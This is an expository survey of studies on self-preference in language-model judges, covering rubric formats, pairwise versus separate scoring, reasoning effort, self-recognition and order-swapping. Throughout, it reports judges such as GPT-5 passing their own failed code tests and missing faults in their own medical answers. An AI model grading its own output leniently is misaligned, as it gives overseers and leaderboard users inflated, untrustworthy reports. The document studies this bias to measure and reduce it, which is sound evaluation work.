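A second experiment, which bears more directly on recognition, told each judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, averaging about 4.9 against 4.5, and it made almost no difference who had really made the selection. So a judge that treats a response as its own can score it higher for that reason alone. The experiment doesn't show whether judges do this without a label. Pombal and colleagues tested both hypotheses on rubric items and found more support for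 recognition than for familiarity.

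## Whether a rubric stops a judge from favouring its own output

Judges can favour their own output even when the rubric consists of yes-or-no items, such as whether a response contains a comma, which should leave little room for bias. In the first systematic test, Pombal and colleagues used twelve models and three benchmarks. All twelve judges significantly favoured their own responses on at least one benchmark, but none did so on all three.

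### One rubric in four formats

The models came from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered the prompts and then judged every model's answers, including its own. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, the rubric items are instructions such as "no commas", which a program can check. On LiveCodeBench, each item is a test that the code must pass. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 items. Medical experts wrote the items, many of which call for judgment.

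The researchers presented the rubric in four formats. With the four-item wine-stain rubric, the formats would look like this:

| Format | What the judge receives | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time | one response and one item, in four separate prompts | yes or no |
| All items at once | one response and four items | four yes-or-no verdicts |
| Overall fraction | one response and four items | a fraction, such as 3/4 |
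| Pairwise comparison | two responses and four items | A, B or tie |

The judge compared each pair of responses in both orders. If it picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other, that winner was kept. If it picked different winners, the result was recorded as a tie.

To compare the formats, all the results were converted into wins, losses and ties between two responses. A judge overestimates a response when it gives a win or a tie to one that should lose according to the program's count.

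Pombal and colleagues tested the nine open-weight judges in all four formats, but only on IFEval. Self-preference was significantly worse in pairwise comparison than in the other three formats, although the pairwise prompt listed the same items. When the judges assessed one item at a time, their self-preference ratios ranged from 1.01 to 1.20. The researchers plot the higher pairwise ratios without giving exact values. Asking for an overall fraction produced about as much self-preference as the itemised formats. Asking about one item at a time produced slightly more than asking about all of them together. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away its own failure.

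It is hard to tell from the ratios how much worse the pairwise format was. On IFEval, eight of the nine open-weight judges passed between 62% and 96% of the items that unrelated models had failed. The prompt asked for only a verdict, and checking a long text for commas is hard for a model that has to answer immediately. When a judge misses a failure, the worse response usually ties with the better one. When judges graded one item at a time, at least 88% of each judge's overestimates were such ties. Missing this many failures also limits how high the ratio can go, as it did for Llama 4 Maverick on code. Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failed items, so its ratio could not exceed 1.04, and it was 1.03.

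Pairwise comparison may produce fewer ties, as it did for the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested, and fewer ties would leave the ratio more room to rise. Suppose a judge that checks items overestimates 80% of its own losing responses and 75% of other models', and that these rates fall to 20% and 15% when it compares responses side by side. The gap is five percentage points in both cases, but the ratio rises from 1.07 to 1.33. The pairwise format may well have increased the bias on IFEval, but the underlying rates would be better evidence of that than the ratios.

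The more important limit is that every format included the criteria, so the experiment can't show how much self-preference the same judges would have had without a rubric.

### Items that a program can check

The remaining results come from judges that checked one item at a time. The table gives the self-preference ratio for six of the twelve. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes 1.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
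|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54* | 1.16* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71* |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |

On IFEval, only Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B (ratio 1.08) significantly favoured themselves. The lack of a significant result for the other judges is weak evidence that they were fair, because the weaker judges missed most failures and the strong ones had few failures of their own to judge. GPT-5 failed 32 items and, as judge, passed seven of them. At its rate for unrelated models it would have passed about five, so its ratio of 1.47 reflects about two extra mistakes.

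LiveCodeBench gives a clearer result, because there are far more failures and some judges are good at finding them. Eight of the twelve judges significantly favoured their own output. GPT-5 had by far the largest ratio, although it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The interval around its ratio, from 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated every test as independent. A single faulty program can fail many tests, and a judge that misreads it may pass it on all of them.

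Qwen 3 235B appears to be the only fair judge. It wrongly marked as passed 6.3% of the tests it had failed itself and 7.6% of those that unrelated models had failed. However, only 65% of its verdicts were correct, and nearly all its errors were passed tests that it marked as failed. The ratio of these two rates doesn't count such errors, so a judge could wrongly fail other models' code far more often than its own and still have a ratio of 1.

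The difficulty of the failures changes the picture for several judges. Pombal and colleagues sorted the responses into bands by the share of verdicts that all twelve judges together got right, then calculated the ratio within each band. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in four of the five bands where it had failures. In the fifth and easiest, where the judges were right 80–90% of the time, GPT-5 passed none of its own failed tests, of which there were about 70. So clear criteria did seem to stop GPT-5 from favouring itself when the failure was easy to see. (GPT-5's own mistakes help to decide which band a response falls into, but it is only one judge in twelve.)

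The same control revealed self-preference in Gemma 3 12B, although its overall ratio of 0.97 suggested none. Over a third of its failed tests were in responses that were easy to judge, so it caught many of its own failures for that reason alone. When its responses were compared with equally difficult ones from unrelated models, its ratio was significantly above 1 in five of six bands, ranging from 1.07 to 1.46.

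Length had a similar effect to difficulty. Across the twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own responses and 5.32 for the longest. Longer code is probably harder to check.

Using a judge from the same family as the model it grades doesn't avoid the problem. As a judge, GPT-oss-120B passed about 30% of the tests that GPT-5 had failed, compared with 20% of those it had failed itself and 3% of those that unrelated models had failed. Some of this must be because GPT-5's failures are subtle. But GPT-5 also passed about 22% of the tests that GPT-oss-120B had failed, compared with 2% of those that unrelated models had failed.

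### Items that medical experts wrote

Most HealthBench items are ones a program can't check. Some describe good behaviour, such as telling an unconscious patient's family to go to hospital. Others describe bad behaviour, such as "is overly verbose", and a response loses points for meeting them. A judge overestimates a response by crediting something good that is missing or overlooking something bad that is present. Both errors count as missed faults here.

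Pombal and colleagues decided which faults were real by a majority vote among five judges: the largest open-weight model from each of four families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vote is an imperfect reference, because five large models scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on HealthBench's own test of judges, where 1 is perfect.

The vote can also hide self-preference because it includes the judge's own family. If GPT-oss-120B wrongly approves its own response and two other judges make the same mistake, the error becomes the reference verdict and the measure no longer counts it as an error. When the researchers left each judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26, showing that a judge that had looked neutral favoured itself. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the ratios of the other ten judges hardly changed.

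The bias also affected the final scores. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, relative to how each judge scored models in general. If a judge scored most models six points below the reference and itself only two points below, its bonus would be four points, even though it had marked itself down. A four-point bonus could change the order of the best models on a leaderboard.

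Self-preference on HealthBench also depends on which models the judge's own responses are compared with. The last column of the table uses only unrelated models whose responses were about as good as the judge's.

| Judge | Own faults missed | Others' faults missed | Ratio | Ratio, similar quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | 1.35 |
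| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Qwen 3 235B's apparent self-preference disappeared, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from appearing to underrate its own output to favouring it. This is probably because, as with code, stronger models' faults are subtler, so the ordinary ratio overstates a strong judge's bias and understates a weak one's.

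GPT-5 also favoured its own output under a stricter check, which used only items that both it and one other model had failed. Its self-preference ratio was 1.30 against GPT-oss-120B, 1.44 against Qwen 3 235B and 1.46 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each comparison includes more than 7,000 items, so these ratios are much more precise than the equivalent ones for code.

The two Llama judges were stricter with their own output than with other models'. Llama 4 Maverick missed 17% of the faults in its own output and 24% of those in unrelated models' output, and neither the quality control nor a different reference vote changed that. But its overall scores showed no significant bias for or against itself, and on LiveCodeBench it favoured itself. A judge that is strict with itself on one rubric may therefore favour itself on another.

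### Which items are most exposed

Judges favoured their own responses more on negative rubric items than on positive ones. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges may be more reluctant to penalise their own responses for a fault than to deny them credit for a strength. But the difference was small. In a regression on about 212,000 verdicts, a negative item raised the odds of a missed fault by an extra 8% when the response was the judge's own.

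The subject of the conversation seemed to matter more. Some HealthBench conversations have a theme. For each theme, the regression estimated how much more the judges' leniency toward their own responses raised the odds of a missed fault than it did in conversations without a theme.

| Theme | Increase in self-leniency (odds ratio) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
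| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

The figures come from 400 of the 5,000 conversations. Their intervals are wide, and the method used to calculate them tends to understate the uncertainty. The figures are therefore good evidence that some themes are worse than others, but not good evidence of which theme is worst.

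Once the regression accounted for theme and other differences, the kind of quality an item tested, such as accuracy or tone, made no detectable difference to self-preference. The simple breakdown, which didn't adjust for these differences, showed low ratios for accuracy and for following instructions. Making items more objective is sensible for other reasons, but this analysis doesn't show that it reduces self-preference.

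The evidence on item length is also mixed. The shortest and longest items had higher ratios than medium-length ones, perhaps because very short items are vague and very long ones are complicated. The regression found no effect of length, but it tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it would have missed a U-shaped pattern.

Agreement between judges is a more practical signal, because an evaluator can measure it on a new rubric without knowing the correct answers. On IFEval, self-preference fell when the researchers dropped the items on which judges often disagreed. But judges can agree because they all miss the same failure, which must have happened often on IFEval, given how many failures the open-weight judges passed. Dropping the items that cause disagreement may also remove the ones that matter most to the people who wrote the rubric, such as whether a doctor would send the patient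 to hospital.

### Reasoning, recognition and familiarity

More reasoning showed no sign of reducing self-preference on IFEval, although it should help if judges favour themselves because they don't check carefully. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.98 at its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three set levels of effort, while the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 84% to 92%. The intervals are too wide to show that reasoning made self-preference worse.

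This is consistent with the benefit of reasoning reported in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, which measured the overestimation rate on a judge's own responses. If reasoning halves the failures a judge misses, on its own responses and on others' equally, that rate halves but the ratio stays the same.

Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges to identify which responses they had written. The researchers then calculated the ratio separately for the responses that a judge had correctly identified as its own and those it had not.

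| Benchmark | Ratio, recognised as own | Ratio, not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

When grading code, judges were lenient toward responses they recognised as their own and strict toward the rest. This fits the hypothesis that recognition causes self-preference, but it is only a correlation. Judges may be more willing both to identify a program as their own and to pass it when it looks competent.

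Familiarity was a weaker explanation. If it alone caused the preference, the ratio should be near 1 among the most predictable quarter of responses. The ratio there was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own responses to give reliable ratios. Familiarity could therefore account for much of the small effect on HealthBench and IFEval, but probably not for all of the effect on LiveCodeBench.

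### Specialist rubrics in science and business

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) provides a second test with expert-written rubrics. Its reference is marking by human specialists, which is better than a vote among models. Specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, such as a memo on how a vaccine fund raises money. For each task they wrote 15 to 60 criteria, without help from language models. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. The specialists then marked whether responses by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 met each criterion. When other specialists repeated some of the marking, agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

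A model judge received one response and one criterion at a time and answered yes or no. Wang and colleagues measured bias as the share of criteria the judge passed minus the share the specialists passed. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for the three models that wrote responses and for Kimi K2, an unrelated model.

| Judge | o3's responses | DeepSeek R1's responses | Grok 4's responses |
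|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| Kimi K2 (version 0905) | +7.5 | +6.1 | +5.2 |

Only o3 gave its own responses the highest mark-up over the specialists' scores. It overrated them by about 1.9 points more than it did the other two models' responses, on average. But Kimi K2 favoured o3's responses by the same amount, so judges in general may tend to overrate o3's reports. DeepSeek R1 scored every model much lower than the specialists did, and was slightly stricter with itself than with Grok 4. Grok 4 gave its highest mark-up to DeepSeek R1.

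Differences of one or two points could also be due to chance, because the judges evaluated only half of the data, which gave about 1,200 verdicts for each model's responses.

These results are reassuring about scores, but they don't rule out a high self-preference ratio. The measure averages over all criteria, including those the response really met, and undeserved passes can cancel out undeserved failures. Even GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench would look like a modest bias on this scale.

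ProfBench also reports that more reasoning tends to increase bias, and suggests that it may strengthen self-preference. Bias here is the gap between the model a judge overrates most and the one it overrates least. Raising reasoning effort from low to high widened this gap for six OpenAI judges, for example from 0.6 to 3.0 points for GPT-oss-120B. Much of the increase went to o3's responses. None of the six judges is o3, so this could be family preference but not self-preference. When o3 judged its own responses, it overrated them by 3.8 points at low effort and 2.0 at high. For the GPT-5 models, which also have a "minimal" setting with almost no reasoning, the gap was widest at that setting. Some reasoning therefore seems to help on ProfBench, while a lot of it may bring back part of the bias.

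### A rubric compared with no rubric

None of these experiments includes a judge without criteria. Yang and colleagues come closest, because they compared a plain request to choose the better response with their own method, which judges five qualities in turn. Their method reduced bias by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would lower the bias of LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased judge in the earlier table, from +0.307 to about +0.21, which is useful for a change of prompt but leaves most of the bias in place.

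Even this only partly tests the criteria, because the judge also gave five verdicts instead of one and the majority decided. Voting could make its choices more consistent whatever the five questions were. For Llama-2-70B, Saha and colleagues found that a majority vote without any criteria reduced the effect of response order more than criteria in a single prompt did. The measure can also fall without the judge becoming fairer. It counts only wins that hold in both orders, so if the new method makes verdicts less consistent, the baseline and the judge's wins for itself both move toward the same chance level, and the difference between them shrinks.

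The choice of criteria may also have reduced self-preference. The two models that decided which responses were equal had scored them on the same five qualities, so a judge that follows those criteria closely should rate the responses about equally and have less reason to pick its own consistently. A rubric written for each prompt could have a larger or smaller effect, and nobody seems to have measured this by testing the same judges with and without the rubric.

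Chae and colleagues' experiment with story elements included newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All ten judges used the same rubric, which covered originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability (how worth telling the story is) and described what the scores meant. Self-preference averaged close to zero but varied between judges, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the criterion.

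The rubric also didn't stop the "your own selection" label from raising scores on all four criteria, by 0.29 to 0.57 points. If the rubric had given the judges a fixed standard, the label should have made no difference. However, the criteria were broad, and a label might have less effect on a narrow question, such as whether the text contains a comma.

A rubric can also introduce self-preference if a model writes it. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for long research reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored over 48.5 out of 50 on all four of the benchmark's measures, far ahead of every other model. Its reports may have been good, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of the lead it deserved. But if the criteria describe the kind of report that Gemini tends to write, even a judge from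 another model family will favour Gemini when it applies them faithfully. The self-preference ratio would not detect this, because it is calculated on the assumption that the criteria define a good response.

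## Comparing responses side by side or scoring each one alone

Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when judges compared two responses than when they scored each one alone, even with the same rubric items. If the side-by-side format causes most of the bias, evaluators should score responses separately and compare the scores. There is good evidence for this approach when one response has a superficial appeal that the criteria don't cover. The evidence is weaker when two responses are close in quality, because separate scores often don't distinguish them.

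### Adding features that should not matter

Tripathi and colleagues tested the two formats by rewriting responses. They started with 400 prompts, each combining a question with three formatting instructions that a program can check. One prompt asked how to pay taxes and required exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and some bullet points. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all three instructions, then rewrote it to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering while still following them. The judge saw both versions and had to consider only the formatting, so the right answer was always a tie.

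Four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families compared the pairs and could declare a tie, but did so for only 2% to 7% of them. When the same judges scored each response alone from 1 to 7, they gave both responses in a pair the same score 85% to 93% of the time. Allowing ties therefore isn't enough to make a judge declare them.

A second experiment used ordinary MT-Bench conversations. The researchers recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, used another model to rewrite the losing response in one of the three styles without changing its content, then had the judge compare the two responses again.

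| Judge | Preference reversed, side by side | Preference reversed, scored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The three styles had almost the same effect, and the large judges were no less affected than the small ones. The pairwise verdicts already combined both orders of the responses, so swapping the order would not have prevented these reversals.

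Part of the gap may come from the scoring scale, though. Suppose a confident tone raises a judge's rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. That is enough to decide every side-by-side comparison of otherwise equal responses. If the judge scores each response alone, both ratings may round to 6, which hides the bias. The MT-Bench experiment also had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so we don't know how many preferences would have reversed after any rewording. And because MT-Bench has no narrow criterion, a more polite or confident answer might reasonably count as better.

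Coarse scores might hide real differences as well as small biases. To test this, the researchers paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Judges could identify the better response whether they compared the two or scored each alone, most reliably when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate. This is the most convincing result against comparison, because a program had established which response was better. However, the judges were all older models and gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so current judges may be harder to distract.

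### Firm choices between equal scores

Yagubyan found a similar mismatch without rewriting anything. The judges picked winners between strong responses even though their average scores for them were 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten. On about 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of the 50 repeated verdicts differed from the most common one. On the least consistent question, 56% differed, which was possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

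These unstable questions fit the view that comparison produces arbitrary winners. But on half of the questions, no more than about 5% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. A judge that picks the same response almost every time, while scoring both at about 9.4, may be reacting to something irrelevant, or it may be detecting a real difference that scores so near the top of a ten-point scale have too little room to show. The study had no human verdicts to distinguish these explanations. Position bias is a third possibility. The paper shuffled the order between trials but also describes response A as the one shown first, so it is unclear whether a stable verdict favoured a response or a position.

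### What comparison recovered in legal work

Legal grading provides the strongest case for comparing responses side by side. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 attorneys evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three levels of quality. The correlations that Nagl cites, .91 for pairwise judgments and .15 for rubric scores, come from this study.

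Those correlations pool the judgments of many attorneys on each task, which makes the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment. In individual comparisons, the attorneys preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. They gave that answer the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

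When the researchers compared answers from different quality levels on the same rubric criterion, about three quarters of the pairs received identical points. The rubrics mostly checked whether an answer covered certain things, and an "excellent" answer often covered no more of them than a "good" one. The rubric totals did not bunch at the top of the scale, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain why they did so badly.

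Length explains much of the attorneys' success at comparing. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers therefore regenerated the lower-quality answers to make them longer than the excellent ones, and some of the attorneys judged 300 of the new pairs. The excellent answer won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% of the new ones. If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. A longer legal answer may deserve to win because it covers more exceptions, but attorneys who simply liked long answers would have produced similar results.

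Model judges showed the same difference between formats. GPT-5.4 preferred the answer from the higher level in 59.9% of comparisons, but its rubric scores put that answer ahead only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. Answers from higher levels earned more points for their content but also lost more through deductions, and removing the deductions improved the rubric ranking substantially. GPT-5.4's rankings also correlated more strongly with the attorneys' when it compared answers (.375) than when it used the rubric (.200). All eight models tested recovered the levels better by comparing answers than by scoring them with the rubric.

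However, the attorneys used the rubric only for scoring and gave an overall preference when they compared answers. JudgmentBench therefore changed both the judging method and the use of a rubric, so it can't show how well comparison works when the judge also has a rubric.

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested that combination on 205 student scripts from four law-school finals in the United States and found that comparing responses was no better than scoring each one alone. According to Nagl, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' grades at .66 to .80 with a plain prompt and at .78 to .93 with the professor's rubric.

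Nagl suggests the two studies differ because real students vary in which legal issues they spot, which a rubric captures well. Overall differences like those in JudgmentBench may be easier for a reader to notice than for a checklist to capture. A rubric that lists the right things may therefore remove most of the advantage of comparing responses. Nagl also cites one study in which pairwise ranking beat absolute scoring on essays and another in which it was harder to fool with adversarial phrases, so comparison isn't always easier to manipulate.

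### Better ordering or better placement

A judge can rank responses well and still score nearly all of them in the same part of the scale. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, separated ranking from spreading out scores, using papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o-mini read each paper's title and abstract. In one method, it scored each paper alone from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss.

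| Measure | Scored alone | Elo from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers' scores | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Weak papers correctly rejected | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Agreement with reviewers, fixed cut-off | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Agreement with reviewers, adjusted cut-off | 0.112 | 0.079 |

The first two rows come from 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of quality, and the last two from all 11,513 scored submissions. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

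Comparing papers and scoring them separately ordered them about equally well. But 97% of the separate scores lay between 6 and 8, and the cut-off for acceptance was 6, so the judge accepted almost everything. The Elo ratings from the comparisons were more spread out, partly because the researchers stretched them to fill the scale from 1 to 10. Huang and Zhou then moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Separate scoring then agreed with the reviewers slightly more than Elo did, with about a quarter as many calls to the model. Comparison had seemed better because of where the scores lay relative to the cut-off, and anyone who knows roughly what share of responses should pass can correct for that.

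Moving a cut-off can't separate responses that have the same score, though. Of the 232 papers, 87 shared the highest score, so scoring each paper alone could not identify a top 20. Tied rubric scores cause the same problem in training.

Comparing papers doesn't guarantee a good order either. A Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records in each round, had a rank correlation with the reviewers of only 0.080. The way an evaluator chooses and combines comparisons can therefore matter more than the decision to compare. These results come from one small model that compared papers on different subjects, so they may not fully apply to comparing two responses to the same prompt.

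### Judging both responses on each criterion

In an intermediate design, the judge assesses both responses on every criterion, and a fixed rule picks the winner. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) set this rule before the judge sees any responses. A language model turns the rubric into a small program, and another program checks that it will run. The judge then judges each response separately on each criterion. The program combines these judgments into one score per response, and the response with the higher score wins. For example, the program might average some of the judgments and cap the total if a response fails a safety check.

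In the wine-stain example, the rubric had no rule for weighing A's bleach warning against B's patch test. Because bleach ruins wool, a program could cap the score of any response without the bleach warning at half the maximum. A would then win in either order, as long as the judge's verdicts on the four items stayed the same.

The researchers tested the design on RubricBench, which has 1,147 response pairs, each with a checklist for its prompt and a human preference. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge for every method. TICK and CheckEval turn the rubric into checklist questions. OpenRubric, another rubric-based method, always picked a winner when it returned a valid verdict.

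| Method | Correct, all pairs | Ties | Correct, decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-Structured Rubrics | 83.62% | 0% | 83.70% |
| OpenRubric | 83.35% | 0% | 84.30% |
| CheckEval | 70.49% | 19.57% | 88.59% |
| TICK | 68.98% | 19.78% | 88.38% |

The second column counts every tie as an error, which penalizes the checklists heavily. If a coin toss had settled their ties, CheckEval would have reached about 80% and TICK about 79%, still a few points below the other two methods. The checklists were the most accurate on the pairs they decided, probably because those pairs were easier.

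The table also gives a rough estimate of how reliable a verdict on a near tie is. If the graph method matched the checklists' 88% accuracy on the pairs they decided, it must have been right on about two thirds of the remaining pairs to reach 83.62% overall. That is better than guessing, so there was some information in the pairs that the checklists could not separate. But it is well below 88%, and an evaluator who sees only the winner can't tell the two kinds of verdict apart.

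The graph itself seems to have added little. Its lead over OpenRubric was 0.27 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 0.51 between its runs. The paper also reports no order-swap test. The design allows the judge to assess the two responses separately or together, and if it sees them together, position bias can still affect its judgment on each criterion. The fixed rule for combining those judgments only prevents that step from adding more bias.

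### Pairwise rewards with and without a rubric

Few studies directly compare a pairwise judge with and without its rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) did so in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, which shares only its main title with the study by Shi and colleagues. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. The pairwise judge had to pick a winner even if the responses were similar, and gave no explanation. The table shows the trained model's scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Without this training, the model scored 0.266.

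| Judge that supplied the reward | Scored alone, with rubric | Pairwise, with rubric | Pairwise, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.312 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.306 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 0.172 | 0.246 |

(The paper describes all the pairwise results as having no rubric, but the pairwise prompt it prints includes one, and only the last Gemini result carries the label "no rubric".)

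For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the format made little difference. With Gemini, pairwise rewards left the model worse than before training, and including the rubric made it worse still. The researchers suggest that Gemini's pairwise preferences are poorly calibrated. Strong position bias could also explain this, but they don't report a flip rate.

This result does not establish that rubrics harm pairwise judges, because results in this study varied a lot between training runs. In a different experiment, a slight change to one setting lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273, so part of the difference between 0.172 and 0.246 could be chance. The score also measures what a model learned from the verdicts, not whether the verdicts were right. Still, the same judge produced a useful reward when it scored each response alone with the rubric, so a rubric does not by itself make a judge reliable in both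 formats.

### Choosing a format

When one response clearly meets the criteria better, scoring each response separately with a rubric is the safer choice. A judge can usually find the better response in either format, but when comparing responses side by side, it is more easily misled if the worse one sounds confident. Separate scoring also takes fewer judgments for larger groups. Ranking eight responses takes eight scores, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts, which may not produce a ranking. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent preferences among three responses in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version, although position bias and noise may account for some of them.

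Near ties are harder, and the best method depends on what the verdict is for. If the aim is to report whether responses meet a standard, equal scores are an acceptable result. If the evaluator has to pick one response or needs a training signal, comparison can add information that the scores lack. It makes sense to score everything first and compare only the tied responses, as Zhu and colleagues did in their medical study, with ties allowed and both orders tested. A response that wins in both orders may still have won on length or tone, so the judge should have to name the deciding criterion. A criterion that repeatedly decides ties and matters to users should be added to the rubric.

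When a pair includes the judge's own output, it is better to score each response separately against specific items, though a judge can still pass its own response on items it fails. The worst case is a near tie between the judge's response and another model's, because the scores can't show which is better and a small self-preference is enough to decide a direct comparison. The judge may well pick the same response in both orders. The evaluator should then record a tie or have an unrelated model compare the two.

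## What swapping the order and averaging can fix

Evaluators who compare responses side by side often judge each pair in both orders. In the additive model, averaging the two results cancels the position term and leaves the other terms, including self-preference, unchanged.

### What the two orders reveal

Let *d* be the judge's leaning toward response A apart from any effect of position, which means the quality gap plus any self-preference. Let *b* be the position term, positive for a judge that favours the first response. Ignoring noise, the leaning toward A is:

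**with A first: *d* + *b***

**with B first: *d* − *b***

If a judge favors one response by *d* and the first position by *b*, its leaning toward that response is *d* + *b* when the response comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second. An evaluator who knew both leanings could calculate *d* and *b* exactly, since half their sum is *d* and half their difference is *b*. But most judges answer only "A", "B" or "tie", which shows the direction of the leaning but not its size. The same response then wins in both orders only if *d* is larger than *b*, ignoring their signs. Otherwise the same position wins both times, and the evaluator usually records a tie. Swapping the order therefore turns position bias into ties, mostly on pairs of similar quality.

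Some judges also give a probability. In the usual logistic model, the leaning is the log-odds of picking A, so a leaning of 0 means a probability of 50% and a leaning of 1 means 73%. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives *d*. Averaging the probabilities instead always picks the same winner, because the average exceeds 50% exactly when the two log-odds add up to more than zero. But the averaged probability is too close to 50%. If *d* is 1 and *b* is 2, the judge picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, although a judge with the same *d* and no position bias would pick A 73% of the time.

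Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculated how much the preference shrinks. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, averaging the probabilities multiplies the leaning by:

**1 − *D*², where *D* is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second**

A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so averaging leaves only 36% of its leaning. Of 15 real judges, the median kept 93% of its sensitivity to quality after averaging, though Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. The shrinkage doesn't change which response wins a pair, but it makes a biased judge look worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

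### Why self-preference survives

Suppose a judge compares its own response with a slightly better one from an unrelated model. The quality gap is −0.4, self-preference adds 0.6, and the position term is 0.5 in favour of whichever response comes first.

| | Own response first | Own response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Self-preference | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
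| Position | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Leaning toward own response | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

The judge's own response wins when it comes first, loses when it comes second, and wins on average even though it is worse. Averaging removes the position term, but self-preference has the same sign in both orders, so it stays in the average. The result looks the same as a real quality gap of 0.2.

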